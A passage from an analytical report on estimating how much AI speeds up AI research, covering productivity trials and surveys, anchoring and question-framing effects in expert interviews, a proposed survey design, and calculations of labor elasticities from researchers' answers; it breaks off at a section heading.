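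METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than these estimates, because the missing people and tasks are likely to be those that AI helps most. This problem will get worse as AI improves, since a trial needs people willing to work without AI. METR's proposed remedies include running shorter experiments with higher pay and giving every participant the same task.

Transcripts of work done with AI avoid the problem, but they have no comparison group. METR (2026) used transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to estimate time savings of about 1.5x to 13x for seven of its technical staff in January 2026. It treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the staff's uplift because they cover only tasks that people chose to do with AI.

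### Self-reported gains in 2026

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 87 software engineers, and tried to measure AI's effect on the value of their work separately from its effect on their speed. The median reported speedup was 3x. To measure value, METR asked how long equally valuable work would have taken without AI, how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement, and what fraction of the value would remain without AI. The median gains in value from these three questions were between 1.4x and 2x. METR intended the first and third questions to give equivalent answers, but the answers differed noticeably. Respondents put the gain in value at 1.3x for March 2025 and 2x for March 2026, and predicted 2.5x for March 2027.

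METR found reasons to think that some of the answers were too high. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. METR could see public work from two of them and is confident that both overstated the gain. The sample could also be biased, because only about 2 percent of the people METR emailed responded.

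In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. In it, Anthropic's staff estimated their own productivity gain at roughly 4 times, a figure METR traces to a Slack poll of 130 people. Greenblatt objected that the card did not make clear what people had been asked or how seriously Anthropic took the number. His own low-confidence guess was about 1.55 times for all work and 1.75 for research engineering. Cunningham and colleagues also think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. If Anthropic's employees overestimated their pace by the same factor as the developers in the 2025 trial, the real gain would be about 2.7 times.

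Anthropic didn't take the poll to mean that its research was progressing four times as fast. It judged that the model fell short of "dramatic acceleration," which it defines roughly as fitting two years of AI progress into one. That is a smaller speedup than the threefold acceleration in METR's pilot study with forecasters. Anthropic expected that doubling the pace of progress would take far more than doubling headcount or output per person, since other inputs would stay constant and research effort has diminishing returns. In a separate survey of 18 people, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffolding. In its September 2026 card for a successor, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic still rated that model well below its human researchers and engineers.

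### From lines of code to research progress

Output is another source of evidence, one that doesn't rely on anyone's impression of their own speed. Anthropic reported that its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in the years from 2021 to 2024. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how much more productive this made them. He assumed that coding had taken half of their time before AI, that the new code was as good as the old, and that AI did nothing for the other half of their work. In a Cobb-Douglas model, researcher uplift is then

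U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time once spent coding.

Researcher uplift barely depends on how easily coding can replace a researcher's other work. It is between 2.75 and 2.91 whether the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5 or 2. At 0.5, they are complements, so researchers put much of the time they save into other work, and their coding must have become about 23 times as fast to produce eight times as much code. At 2, they are good substitutes, so researchers spend more of the day coding, which must then be only about 4.8 times as fast.

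The quality of the code matters more. Kwa gets 2.3 to 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. Developers in the 2025 trial also seem to have written more lines when they could use AI, with a central estimate of roughly 1.8 times as many. Correcting for this too lowers Kwa's range to 1.8–2.1. His central estimate is about 2.5. Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, thought this relied too much on a single metric and suggested that Anthropic might be producing only about 2.5 times as much useful code. The simple formula would then give an uplift of 1.6, almost the same as Greenblatt's guess.

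Kwa then guesses that Anthropic's overall research and development would go twice as fast at a researcher uplift of about 3.5. This implies a labor elasticity of ln 2 / ln 3.5, or about 0.55. But it isn't independent evidence for that value, because he calculated the threshold from a formula of Greenblatt's:

speed of AI research = (serial speed of labor)^0.55 × (compute)^0.45

Greenblatt chose these exponents by judgment and finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor. Across that range, doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of 2.7 to 10.

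The threshold also depends on what has to double. Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs, which faster research doesn't affect. With that split, research has to go 2.5 times as fast to double the pace of all AI progress, and that requires an uplift of about 5.3. Anthropic's estimate of the threshold was roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about 40 if the observed uplift was 4. The table shows the labor elasticity that each estimate implies.

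| Estimate | Uplift needed for a doubling | What doubles | Implied labor elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5 | AI research and development | 0.55 |
| Redwood Research | 5.3 | All AI progress | 0.42 |
| AI Futures Project's model, according to Greenblatt | about 8 | All AI progress | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | about 40 | All AI progress | 0.19 |

Greenblatt was very skeptical of Anthropic's estimate and thought a fortyfold uplift would much more than double the pace. But if the uplift in the poll was inflated, the real threshold would be below 40 too, and the disagreement would be smaller than it looks.

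None of these elasticities comes from observing progress and labor at the same company. The closest pair of figures dates from around February 2026. In a survey of 16 Anthropic employees about Claude Opus 4.6, the median reported productivity gain was twofold. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on a podcast that coding models were giving a total speedup of perhaps 15 to 20 percent. If both figures are right and Amodei meant overall progress, the labor elasticity is between 0.20 and 0.26, close to the 0.24 implied by the average answer in Forethought's interviews. If the employees overestimated by a factor of 1.5, their real productivity gain was about 1.3-fold and the elasticity is roughly 0.5 to 0.6. A plausible error in the self-reports would therefore move the estimate from the pessimists' range to Greenblatt's.

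### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues use uplift to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without growth in human labor or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. They estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that efficiency grows in proportion to effort. They also estimate that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 raises a model's score by about 6.5 points. For the feedback to sustain itself, a gain of 6.5 points must in turn multiply research effort by at least 2.7, an increase of about 15 percent per point.

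Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly established any gain from AI. Even if uplift has since grown from nothing to the fourfold gain in the Mythos Preview card, it has grown only about 9 percent per point. Growth of 15 percent per point would have produced about a ninefold uplift. The real figure is probably below 9 percent, because the poll likely overstates the gain and labor is only one input to research. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, a fourfold uplift raises research effort about 2.1-fold, or 5 percent per point.

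Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but appears to be getting stronger. An average over 16 points could hide a recent increase. For example, if uplift went from 2 to 4 over the last four points, the same method would give a recent gain of 19 percent per point, which is above the threshold. Even a strong result today would not rule out a labor limit later.

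### Growing compute and small gains in labor

Compute has grown while researchers adopted these tools. Kwa estimates that it grows about threefold a year, which in Greenblatt's formula raises research input by a factor of about 1.6 on its own. If a company's research input doubled over a year, AI and any new staff together would account for only a factor of 1.2. The pace of progress is even harder to interpret, because if ideas get harder to find, research input has to keep growing just to keep that pace steady.

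Unlike the copies in Forethought's interviews, AI labor at a real company uses compute that could have gone to experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

The observed gains in labor are too small to show where a ceiling on the speedup might be, as are the modest increases that surveys ask about. In the CES function with equal weights, even a fourfold gain in labor gives a speedup of 1.6 when ρ is −1 and 2.0 when ρ is 0, and the uncertainty about uplift is much larger than that difference. Greenblatt limits his formula to increases of less than about thirtyfold. Applied to 900 times the labor, it would give a speedup of at least 42 if the whole increase were in serial speed, more than twice the highest answer in Forethought's interviews.

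Estimates from company data cover much larger changes in compute per employee, but they depend heavily on how researchers measure compute, as Whitfill and Wu's two opposite results showed. Cunningham and colleagues call these findings inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly assign different amounts of labor and experiment compute to their teams. This would be expensive, though using AI labor instead of people would reduce the cost. The cheapest option they suggest is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. These questions are hypothetical too, but managers have more experience with a doubling than with a 900-fold increase. Unlike a question about labor alone, the three answers together could also show whether labor and compute are complements. If they are, doubling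 both should speed up progress by more than the product of the two separate speedups. With equal weights and a ρ of −1, for example, each doubling alone gives a speedup of 1.33, so the product is 1.78, while doubling both gives 2. Managers' answers would have to be quite precise to show a difference of that size.

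## How wording, anchors and choice of respondents move the answers

People asked hypothetical questions about extra labor form their answers during the interview rather than recalling them, and they draw partly on what the interviewer has just said. Two careful studies of the same people could therefore produce different speedups. Studies of different people could also produce different speedups, even with identical wording.

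### What Forethought's respondents heard first

Forethought's written script mentions the number 30 six times before the first question, three times for the number of copies and three times for their speed, but it never mentions the combined multiple of 900. The later question about the overall pace covers 3, 10 and 30 years' worth of progress. A respondent who needed a starting point could have taken 30 and adjusted it downward for bottlenecks. The highest estimate of the overall speedup is 20, which is consistent with anchoring on 30 but also with a sincere belief that compute limits the speedup. The number could also have raised the answer of someone inclined to say 2 and lowered that of someone inclined to say 200.

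Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes an anchoring experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 percent when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45 percent when it stopped at 65. Anchoring affects experts too. In Northcraft and Neale's *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), estate agents who inspected a house valued it more highly when they had seen a higher asking price.

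Grace and colleagues cite a far larger effect in a study by Karger and colleagues, who asked college graduates about existential risks from AI. The estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked, and people who saw example odds of unlikely events gave much lower estimates. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers may be less susceptible because of their expertise and training with numbers. Estimates of speedups also have less room to vary than estimates of tiny probabilities. Unlike the number from the wheel of fortune, the 30 in Forethought's scenario is relevant information that respondents should use, so it is hard to say how much influence is too much.

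The interviewer's wording probably pushed answers up, since a respondent who expected abundant labor to achieve little would have had to go against it throughout the interview. The script describes the study as an attempt to learn how much "abundant" AI labor could speed up progress, which assumes some speedup, and it repeats "abundant" in capital letters after describing the scenario. The interviewer then asks whether an "army of AI researchers" could add very large amounts of value despite the bottlenecks. Near the end, the interviewer asks about tasks that could bring massive gains, and gives five years' worth of progress as an example.

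Asking about bottlenecks before the overall pace probably lowered the estimates. The interviewer says they are particularly curious about bottlenecks, then asks for any the respondent hasn't mentioned. Respondents then estimate the overall pace with reasons for a low number fresh in mind. The interviewer also asks whether abundant labor could get around each bottleneck, which partly offsets this effect.

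A result from the AI Impacts surveys suggests that the order of questions can matter. In 2023, researchers gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116. The gap is odd because an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. But people who received the occupation question had first predicted dates for four specific occupations, including surgeon and AI researcher, and then named one that they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about the hardest cases first may have made full automation seem more distant. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and some people may see less of a connection between tasks and occupations than the survey's designers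 did.

The list of four efficiency gains in Forethought's interviews again pushes toward higher estimates, because it suggests ways around the compute bottleneck and describes the first gain as an ideal in which no experiment ever has a bug. Respondents heard the list early if they mentioned compute, so those most worried about compute were the most likely to hear counterarguments before finishing their estimates. If the list did raise answers, it would have raised the low ones most and made the five researchers appear to agree more than they did.

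One respondent, who found the idea of a "software-only singularity" terrifying, was glad to hear that people considered compute a bottleneck. The interviewer had evidently told the respondent something about the other answers. If this happened before the respondent estimated the pace, it could have lowered the estimate, and the widespread agreement about compute would be less independent than it looks. The remark also shows that a respondent can have a reason to hope for a low speedup.

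The interviews can't show how large any of these effects were, or whether they raised or lowered the average overall. All five researchers heard essentially the same script, so there is no group to compare them with.

### Times faster, years needed and progress lost

There are at least three ways to ask experts about a speedup: how many times faster progress would be, how long a given number of years' worth of progress would take, or how much less progress there would have been with less labor. Forethought's interviewer asked for both the speedup and the time needed, but the published estimates of the overall pace are all expressed as the time needed.

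| Question | Numbers that may pull the answer | Effect of a small change in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many times faster would progress be? | The increase in labor, such as 30 | Going from 4 to 5 raises the speedup by a quarter |
| How long would ten years' worth of progress take? | Ten years, or one year as the shortest round number | Going from two years to one doubles the speedup |
| How much less progress would half the labor have produced? | 50 percent, the loss if progress is proportional to labor | Going from 25 to 30 percent greatly changes the estimate for a hundredfold increase |

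Answers in years are easy to picture, but people tend to round them. Someone who thinks in whole years can't express a speedup above 3 for three years' worth of progress, or above 10 for ten years' worth. Rounding may explain why Researcher 5's speedup appears to grow from 3 to between 5 and 10 as the horizon lengthens. If this researcher expected a constant speedup of 6, three years' worth of progress would take six months, which they might round up to a year, and ten years' worth would take one year and eight months, which is within the range of one to two years that they gave.

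The average also depends on whether answers are expressed as times or as speedups. If one person says that ten years' worth of progress would take one year and another says five, their average is three years, a speedup of about 3.3. But their individual speedups are 10 and 2, which average to 6. The geometric mean gives a speedup of about 4.5 either way.

Asking about less labor has the advantage that most researchers have worked on a short-staffed team, whereas none has had 30 fast copies of every colleague. The answers also have to lie between 0 and 100 percent, although in the 2023 AI Impacts survey they still clustered suspiciously at both ends of that scale. The 2016 version gave 50 and 20 as example answers, which could also have acted as anchors.

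Forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys depended heavily on the form of the question. Grace and colleagues asked a random half of their respondents for the probability that machines would outperform humans at every task within 10, 20 and 40 years. They asked the other half how many years it would take for the probability to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. In 2023, the first group put the 50 percent point 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. Asking about fixed years also produced later predictions in 2016 and 2022. The listed years may have suggested a range of sensible answers, but the comparison doesn't isolate the reason.

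An estimate of how long ten years' worth of progress would take is also an estimate of when something will happen. If the question's wording had an effect of the same size here, an answer of two years could become four, and the speedup would fall from 5 to 2.5. This is only an illustration, because Grace and colleagues asked when a milestone would arrive, not how fast progress would be with more labor. But a factor of two would be large compared with many of the disagreements between forecasters.

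Not every change in wording matters, though. In 2023, half of the respondents to a question about safety research saw an extra example of such research, and it made no difference to their answers. Three differently worded questions about human extinction had medians of 5 or 10 percent. Comparisons between surveys can also remain valid when framing has a large effect. The two forms of the question gave different estimates in 2023, but even the longer one, 34 years, was shorter than the 2022 survey's combined estimate of 37 years, so the shift toward earlier dates was real.

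### Whether respondents notice the size of the increase

People can also give similar answers to questions about very different quantities. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The respondents were members of the public deciding what to pay, not experts making a technical estimate, so the result may not carry over to AI researchers. But someone asked to imagine 900 times as much labor might also respond to the idea of a huge workforce rather than to the specific number.

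Forethought gave all its respondents the same increase in labor, and AI Impacts asked everyone about the same halving, so neither study can show how answers depend on the amount of labor. If Forethought had told some researchers about three copies working three times as fast, a ninefold increase, and they had also given an average speedup of about 5, they might have ignored the numbers, or they might believe that the benefits of more labor run out quickly.

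Asking about a small increase in labor helps separate these explanations. With twice the labor and the same compute, a speedup of 5 would mean that each additional researcher contributes far more than the existing ones, which hardly anyone believes. Someone who answers 5 for both a doubling and a 900-fold increase has almost certainly ignored the numbers in the question, whereas someone who answers 1.4 for a doubling, 4 for thirtyfold and 5 for 900-fold probably believes the speedup has a ceiling.

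### Who answers

Owen's 2024 interviews with eight researchers and engineers for Epoch AI show how much an answer can depend on a person's job. Owen found them through recent publications, professional connections and referrals. Four had helped develop large language models at leading companies or open-source projects, and the others worked on topics such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Two expected AI to automate much of the engineering in AI research within five years, four expected better assistants but little full automation, and two expected only modest help. One of the pessimists thought AI assistance could improve productivity by at most 20 to 50 percent, and considered even that optimistic.

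Owen's respondents disagreed even when he asked them to imagine the same AI agent, one that could carry out a well-defined experiment on its own. Five thought it would significantly accelerate AI research, and one of them expected it to automate 60 percent of their working time. If the rest of their work took as long as before, that person would work 2.5 times as fast. The other three thought the agent would make little difference, and one expected it to save hours or days in a project of several months. Saving a week in six months would be a speedup of only about 4 percent. Owen cautions that the hours saved may not reflect the effect on progress, but the answers differ so much that the mix of jobs in a small sample could determine its average.

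The two pessimists thought agents with these abilities would be less useful because the hard part of research lies elsewhere, though they did not necessarily doubt that such agents would exist. One argued that researchers need to write new code themselves to understand their results. This is a view about what labor contributes, but forecasters could easily mistake it for a view about how capable AI will become.

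People's experience of compute also depends on their work. Participants who ran small experiments barely mentioned running them as a separate task, while those who worked on large ones described it as a considerable challenge. A panel mostly of people who run small experiments might therefore overestimate what labor could do at a leading company. Three of the eight participants raised compute as an obstacle to automation, although the interview outline contains no question about it. They worried that automated researchers might need so much compute that companies would rather use it for experiments and larger models. Forethought's scenario excludes this problem by giving the copies their own chips, so these three might have given higher speedups for that scenario than their general outlook suggests.

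In March 2026, Field and colleagues published interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers they had invited. The interviews allow a comparison between institutions, since the participants included seven people at leading AI companies, four who had left such companies and nine in academia. Seven participants were found through literature searches for terms such as "intelligence explosion," so they had already written about the subject as supporters, critics or inventors of relevant methods. Eight came from conference workshops, and ten from professional networks and recommendations. To limit bias in this last group, Field and colleagues asked participants to recommend people who might disagree with them.

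Academics were more skeptical of explosive growth than company researchers were, possibly for several reasons. Participants at companies said their leaders encouraged discussion of the subject. One former employee attributed the difference to having seen from the inside how quickly AI improved and how old arguments that it would stop kept proving wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and one said colleagues might see anyone who raised such scenarios as a crackpot. But people who believe in rapid progress are also more likely to leave academia for a company, and skeptics pointed out that companies have an incentive to exaggerate for their investors. The interviews can't separate the effect of experience, which could make company researchers better judges, from those of selection and incentives, which could make them worse.

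People who disagree about explosive growth also may not disagree as much about speedups. One doctoral student doubted that current language models could come up with ideas that change the direction of research. This doubt doesn't apply to Forethought's scenario, because the copies are as capable as the people they replace. An academic who considers an intelligence explosion unlikely for this reason could still expect a large speedup from such copies. Field and colleagues did not ask for speedup estimates, so we can't tell from their interviews how much of the gap would remain.

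The interviewer's questions could also have influenced the answers. Before asking about positive feedback and an intelligence explosion, the interviewer asked whether participants had read *AI 2027* and described its scenario to those who didn't know it. A vivid story of AI systems rapidly improving themselves can make that outcome seem more plausible, or make a skeptic more eager to object. The first author alone developed the categories for analyzing the transcripts, and an AI system, Claude, sorted participants' positions for the charts. No one measured whether a second person would have categorized the answers the same way, so small differences between groups mean little.

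A large survey can also miss the people who know most about companies' compute. Grace and colleagues compared random samples of 369 people who had responded in 2023 and 589 who hadn't. Industry researchers were only 61 percent as common among the respondents as among the nonrespondents. The survey's overall response rate was 15 percent, even though respondents received $50 or an equivalent reward. Respondents who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task 11 years earlier than other respondents did, whereas years in the field and number of citations made no significant difference. Selecting respondents by region might therefore change the answers more than selecting them by seniority or citations.

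### A questionnaire that measures these effects

A better survey would specify the details that Forethought left open and randomly vary those that might bias the answers. Every respondent would read the same description, in which the company has the chips it would have had anyway and any AI workers run on additional chips. The description would also say that the workers are as capable as the current staff, that their abilities stay constant, and that "progress" means only software progress.

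The main question could be: "Over the next twelve months, how many months' worth of progress would the company make, at the pace of the past year?" An answer of 36 means a speedup of 3, and an answer of 6 means half the past year's pace. Fixing the calendar period keeps compute the same in every case. Because this could introduce its own framing effect, a random half of respondents would instead estimate how long twelve months' worth of progress would take.

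| Part | Change in labor | Cases, in random order |
|---|---|---|
| Number | More researchers at ordinary speed | 2, 10 and 30 times as many |
| Speed | The same researchers, thinking and working faster | 2, 10 and 30 times as fast |
| Both | More researchers who are also faster | 30 times as many, each 30 times as fast |
| Slower | The same researchers, thinking and working more slowly | Half and a tenth of today's speed |

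The parts would also appear in random order, except that the combined case would come last so that its large numbers can't influence the other answers. Asking about number and speed separately would show how much respondents discount the extra researchers for duplicated work. The combined case repeats Forethought's 900-fold increase and provides a check, because its speedup should be at least as large as the speedup from either change alone.

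Random order matters because a person's answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) first asked people whether they would listen to an unpleasant noise for an arbitrary amount of money. That amount influenced how much people later demanded, but they still demanded more for longer noises. Likewise, a respondent's first speedup estimate could be largely arbitrary, and the later ones could be consistent with it. Comparing the first answers of people who started with different multiples would reveal this, while each person's full set of answers would show how they expect the benefit of labor to change.

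The questions about slower speeds let respondents test the argument about slow researchers against their own numbers. Suppose someone expects about one month's worth of progress in a year at a tenth of today's speed, but only 18 months' worth at ten times today's speed. After the last question, the interviewer would show them both numbers and ask why the benefit of speed falls off so sharply near the speed of human thought. They might explain that companies have built their methods and staffing around that speed, or they might revise one of the answers. The survey should keep both the original and revised numbers.

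Half of the respondents would discuss bottlenecks before giving any numbers and the other half afterward. Everyone would then see the list of possible efficiency gains and could change their estimates, which would measure the list's effect directly. Interviewers would not reveal anything about other people's answers until the end.

To reduce selection effects, the organizers could draw names from staff and author lists instead of their own contacts, and set quotas for people who run large experiments, people who run small ones and academics. They could tell invitees only that the survey is about the future of AI progress, as Grace and colleagues did. Respondents would report the usual size of their experiments, how long they wait for chips and when they expect AI research to become fully automated. Analysts could then check whether any of these answers predicts respondents' estimates of the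 speedup.

Such a survey could be fairly small. If answers vary as much on a logarithmic scale as the averages of Forethought's five researchers do, about 23 people per version would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a wording change that doubles the estimated speedup. Detecting a 1.5-fold effect would take about 67 per version. Because the organizers would assign each variation independently, they could use the same respondents for every wording comparison. About 46 people would therefore be enough to test both the form of the question and the early discussion of bottlenecks for a twofold effect. Comparing company researchers with academics at the same precision would take about 23 of each.

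## Calculating an elasticity from an answer

Until someone runs a survey like that, forecasters who want a labor elasticity have to infer it from answers to other questions. The five interviews provide the most detailed answers they have. The calculation is short, but it requires assumptions that the researchers never stated, and these can more than double the result. Forethought published no elasticities. The ones below are new calculations from the answers it published, and none of the respondents has checked these calculations.

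### The uncorrected elasticity

Under the power law, 900 times the labor gives a speedup S equal to 900^ε. Solving for the elasticity gives

ε = ln S / ln 900

The denominator is 6.80. Researcher 2 expected five years' worth of progress in 18 months, a speedup of 3.3. Its logarithm is 1.20, so the elasticity is 0.18. Researcher 1's lowest answer, 1.5, gives an elasticity of 0.06, and Researcher 3's answer of 20 gives 0.44. At these elasticities, ten times the labor would speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 according to Researcher 1's answer, 1.5 according to Researcher 2's and 2.8 according to Researcher 3's.

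Doubling any answer adds 0.10 to the elasticity calculated from it. If the wording of the question led Researcher 2 to halve their answer, their elasticity should be 0.28 instead of 0.18. This small correction would quadruple the predicted speedup at a million times the labor.

Cunningham and colleagues define an elasticity as the slope of the curve at one point when both axes are logarithmic. This slope is constant only for a power law. The formula above gives the average slope between today's labor and 900 times as much. If the slope falls as labor grows, this average is too low for the next doubling of labor and too high for any increase beyond 900-fold.

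### Thirty copies at thirty times the speed

The figure of 900 treats 30 copies of a researcher as equal to one copy working 30 times as fast. A parallel penalty, λ, discounts the number of copies but not their speed:

effective labor = 30^λ × 30

With a λ of 0.5, thirty copies are equivalent to a 5.5-fold gain in speed, and the whole increase is equivalent to about 164 times today's labor at ordinary speed. The logarithm of 164 is 5.10, three quarters of the logarithm of 900, so every elasticity rises by a third, to 0.08 for Researcher 1, 0.24 for Researcher 2 and 0.59 for Researcher 3.

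The value of 0.5 for λ is an assumption, but an error in it would have a limited effect on the elasticities. With λ between 0.3 and 0.7, the values that Greenblatt and Lifland used for their imagined companies, effective labor is between 83 and 324 times today's. Even if the extra copies added nothing, the thirtyfold speed would remain, and the elasticities would be twice their uncorrected values.

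Trammell explains why some penalty is likely. Some calculations in training runs and experiments must wait for earlier ones, so a company with more chips can run more experiments at once but needs better technology, such as faster chips, to shorten each one. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find. Only this need for coordination is a reason to discount the number of copies more than their speed, because a very fast researcher has to wait for an experiment just as thirty ordinary ones do. The waiting lowers the elasticity itself.

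AI copies may be easier to coordinate than people. Trammell points out that they can start with identical knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. He expects a large one-time gain from this. But identical systems have similar biases, and he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. The copies in Forethought's scenario are as diverse as the company's current staff, but the thirty copies of each person would probably often think of the same experiment.

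Trammell also rejects a constant λ, because it implies that enough researchers could produce any pace of progress. He argues that the available tools for dividing and combining research limit how much of it can usefully happen at once, and that better tools raise this limit. A λ that is accurate for thirty copies could therefore be much too high for thirty thousand.

He doesn't estimate λ and writes that the question has barely been studied. He proposes testing it by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a well-defined problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and seeing how much progress they make in a fixed time. The test would have to separate duplicated work from the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

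Recent experiments with AI agents come close to this. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), four agents working in parallel did better than one on three of four tasks, scoring 21 percent higher on one of them. They did no better on the fourth, nanochat-autoresearch, which involves improving the training of a small language model. That task is the most similar to Trammell's proposal and to the work of an AI company, but a result from four agents on one problem is weak evidence.

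*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports that 20 independent agents achieve 60 to 94 percent of the gain that about 100 achieve. As the number of agents grew from 10 to 20, each additional one raised the score by 1.27 percent when they worked in teams and by 0.64 percent when they worked alone. This supports Trammell's view that the penalty depends on how researchers organize their work. But these figures don't translate into a λ, because test scores don't measure the pace of progress and the last few points may be harder to get.

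We can calculate λ from the times groups take to reach the same score, because every group then has to solve equally difficult problems. *Agensh* (2026) describes groups of agents that had six hours to reproduce pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. Groups of 128 agents passed 30 percent of the tests by the 30-minute checkpoint, while groups of 32 needed until the 60-minute checkpoint and groups of 8 until the 90-minute one. Sixteen times as many agents were therefore about three times as fast, which gives a λ of ln 3 / ln 16, or 0.40. If the checkpoints were half an hour apart, the larger groups may have been only twice as fast, or more than three times as fast, so the results show only that λ is at least 0.25. Adding agents helped less in the largest groups. After six hours, one agent passed 34 percent of the tests, 128 agents passed 51 percent and 1,024 agents passed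 55 percent. Rebuilding a known program is also easier to divide than research, where nobody knows in advance what the parts are.

*AIRA_2* (2026) gives a formula for how well AI research agents perform depending on their number and running time, and it fits the tested combinations closely. But the formula assumes diminishing returns, and it implies that enough agents could approach a perfect score however little time they have. Trammell objects to this kind of extrapolation, and a close fit at modest numbers of agents does not justify it.

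Estimates of λ from the history of technology measure how much to discount all research effort, including effort from faster work. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* presents the standard law of idea production, which has the same form as the earlier equation for experiment compute, but with total research effort in place of compute. Under this law, a λ of 0.5 would reduce the 900-fold increase to 30 instead of 164. Tadepalli adds that the level of technology has no natural unit, so λ can be estimated from data on past progress only in combination with other parameters. A forecaster therefore can't take λ from such a study and apply it to the number of copies alone.

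### Progress that comes from growing compute

The respondents estimated the pace of all AI progress, and compute kept growing in the scenario. Some progress would therefore have continued at its usual pace whatever the copies did. If growing compute supplies a share c of ordinary progress and the copies speed up only the rest, then

software speedup = (S − c) / (1 − c)

With c at one half, the required software speedup is 2S − 1. An overall speedup of 1.5 therefore requires a software speedup of 2, and an overall speedup of 20 requires a software speedup of 39.

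One half is a reasonable round number for software's share of progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates that algorithms become about 3.5 times as efficient each year. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, software supplies 45 percent of the growth in effective compute. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* finds a similar split by having more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers do professional tasks using various models. Better algorithms accounted for 44 percent of the yearly reduction in the time they needed. Greenblatt's estimate for AI progress in general is higher, about two thirds.

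The table applies both corrections, with λ and c at 0.5.

| Answer | Overall speedup | Uncorrected elasticity | With parallel penalty | Software speedup | Elasticity with both corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1, 3 years' worth | 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Researcher 1, 10 years' worth | 2–2.5 | 0.10–0.13 | 0.14–0.18 | 3–4 | 0.22–0.27 |
| Researcher 1, 30 years' worth | 3 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 5 | 0.32 |
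| Researcher 2, 5 years' worth | 3.3 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 5.7 | 0.34 |
| Researcher 3, 60 years' worth | 20 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 39 | 0.72 |
| Researcher 4, 3 years' worth | 10 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 19 | 0.58 |
| Researcher 4, 10 years' worth | 2.5–3.3 | 0.13–0.18 | 0.18–0.24 | 4–5.7 | 0.27–0.34 |
| Researcher 5, 3 years' worth | 3 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 5 | 0.32 |
| Researcher 5, 10 years' worth | 5–10 | 0.24–0.34 | 0.32–0.45 | 9–19 | 0.43–0.58 |

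The average speedup of about 5 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.24 before the corrections and 0.43 after them. Greenblatt finds anything from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible for the effect of faster labor on AI research, so the average answer falls within his range only after the corrections. Some of the apparent disagreement between forecasters and these five researchers could come from comparing elasticities that describe different things.

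The compute correction is only right if respondents understood the question as intended. The script includes the reminder that "the compute available is the same in both scenarios," which should mean the same compute on any given date. But someone asked about ten years' worth of progress could have imagined the copies starting with the compute that ten years of growth would provide. Their answer would then include a gain from compute rather than labor, and their real elasticity would be lower than the one in the table.

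Subtracting a fixed share also leaves out the compute that software progress needs. In the standard law, ideas get harder to find as software improves, and growing inputs normally make up for this. The copies would reach the harder ideas sooner, before compute had grown enough to compensate.

Researcher 5's first answer, which implies five years' worth of software progress in one year, shows how much this could matter. If research effort normally grows 1.6-fold a year, the effect of compute growth alone in Greenblatt's formula, and this growth just keeps the pace of progress steady, then each year's worth of progress takes 1.6 times as much effort as the one before. Five years' worth takes 1 + 1.6 + 2.6 + 4.1 + 6.6, or about 16 times the effort of an ordinary year. The copies would then have to raise research effort 16-fold instead of fivefold, which would make the elasticity 0.54 instead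 of 0.32.

The same calculation does not work for long horizons. Researcher 1's final answer implies fifty years' worth of software progress in ten years, which would take more than 100 million times the usual effort, far more than 900 times the labor could provide. Researcher 1 must have assumed that the copies would improve over time, or that ideas get harder to find much more slowly than the rate used in the calculation. The answers about three years' worth of progress depend less on such assumptions, so they are the safest to convert, although Researchers 2 and 3 did not give any.

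### Fitting a curve with a ceiling

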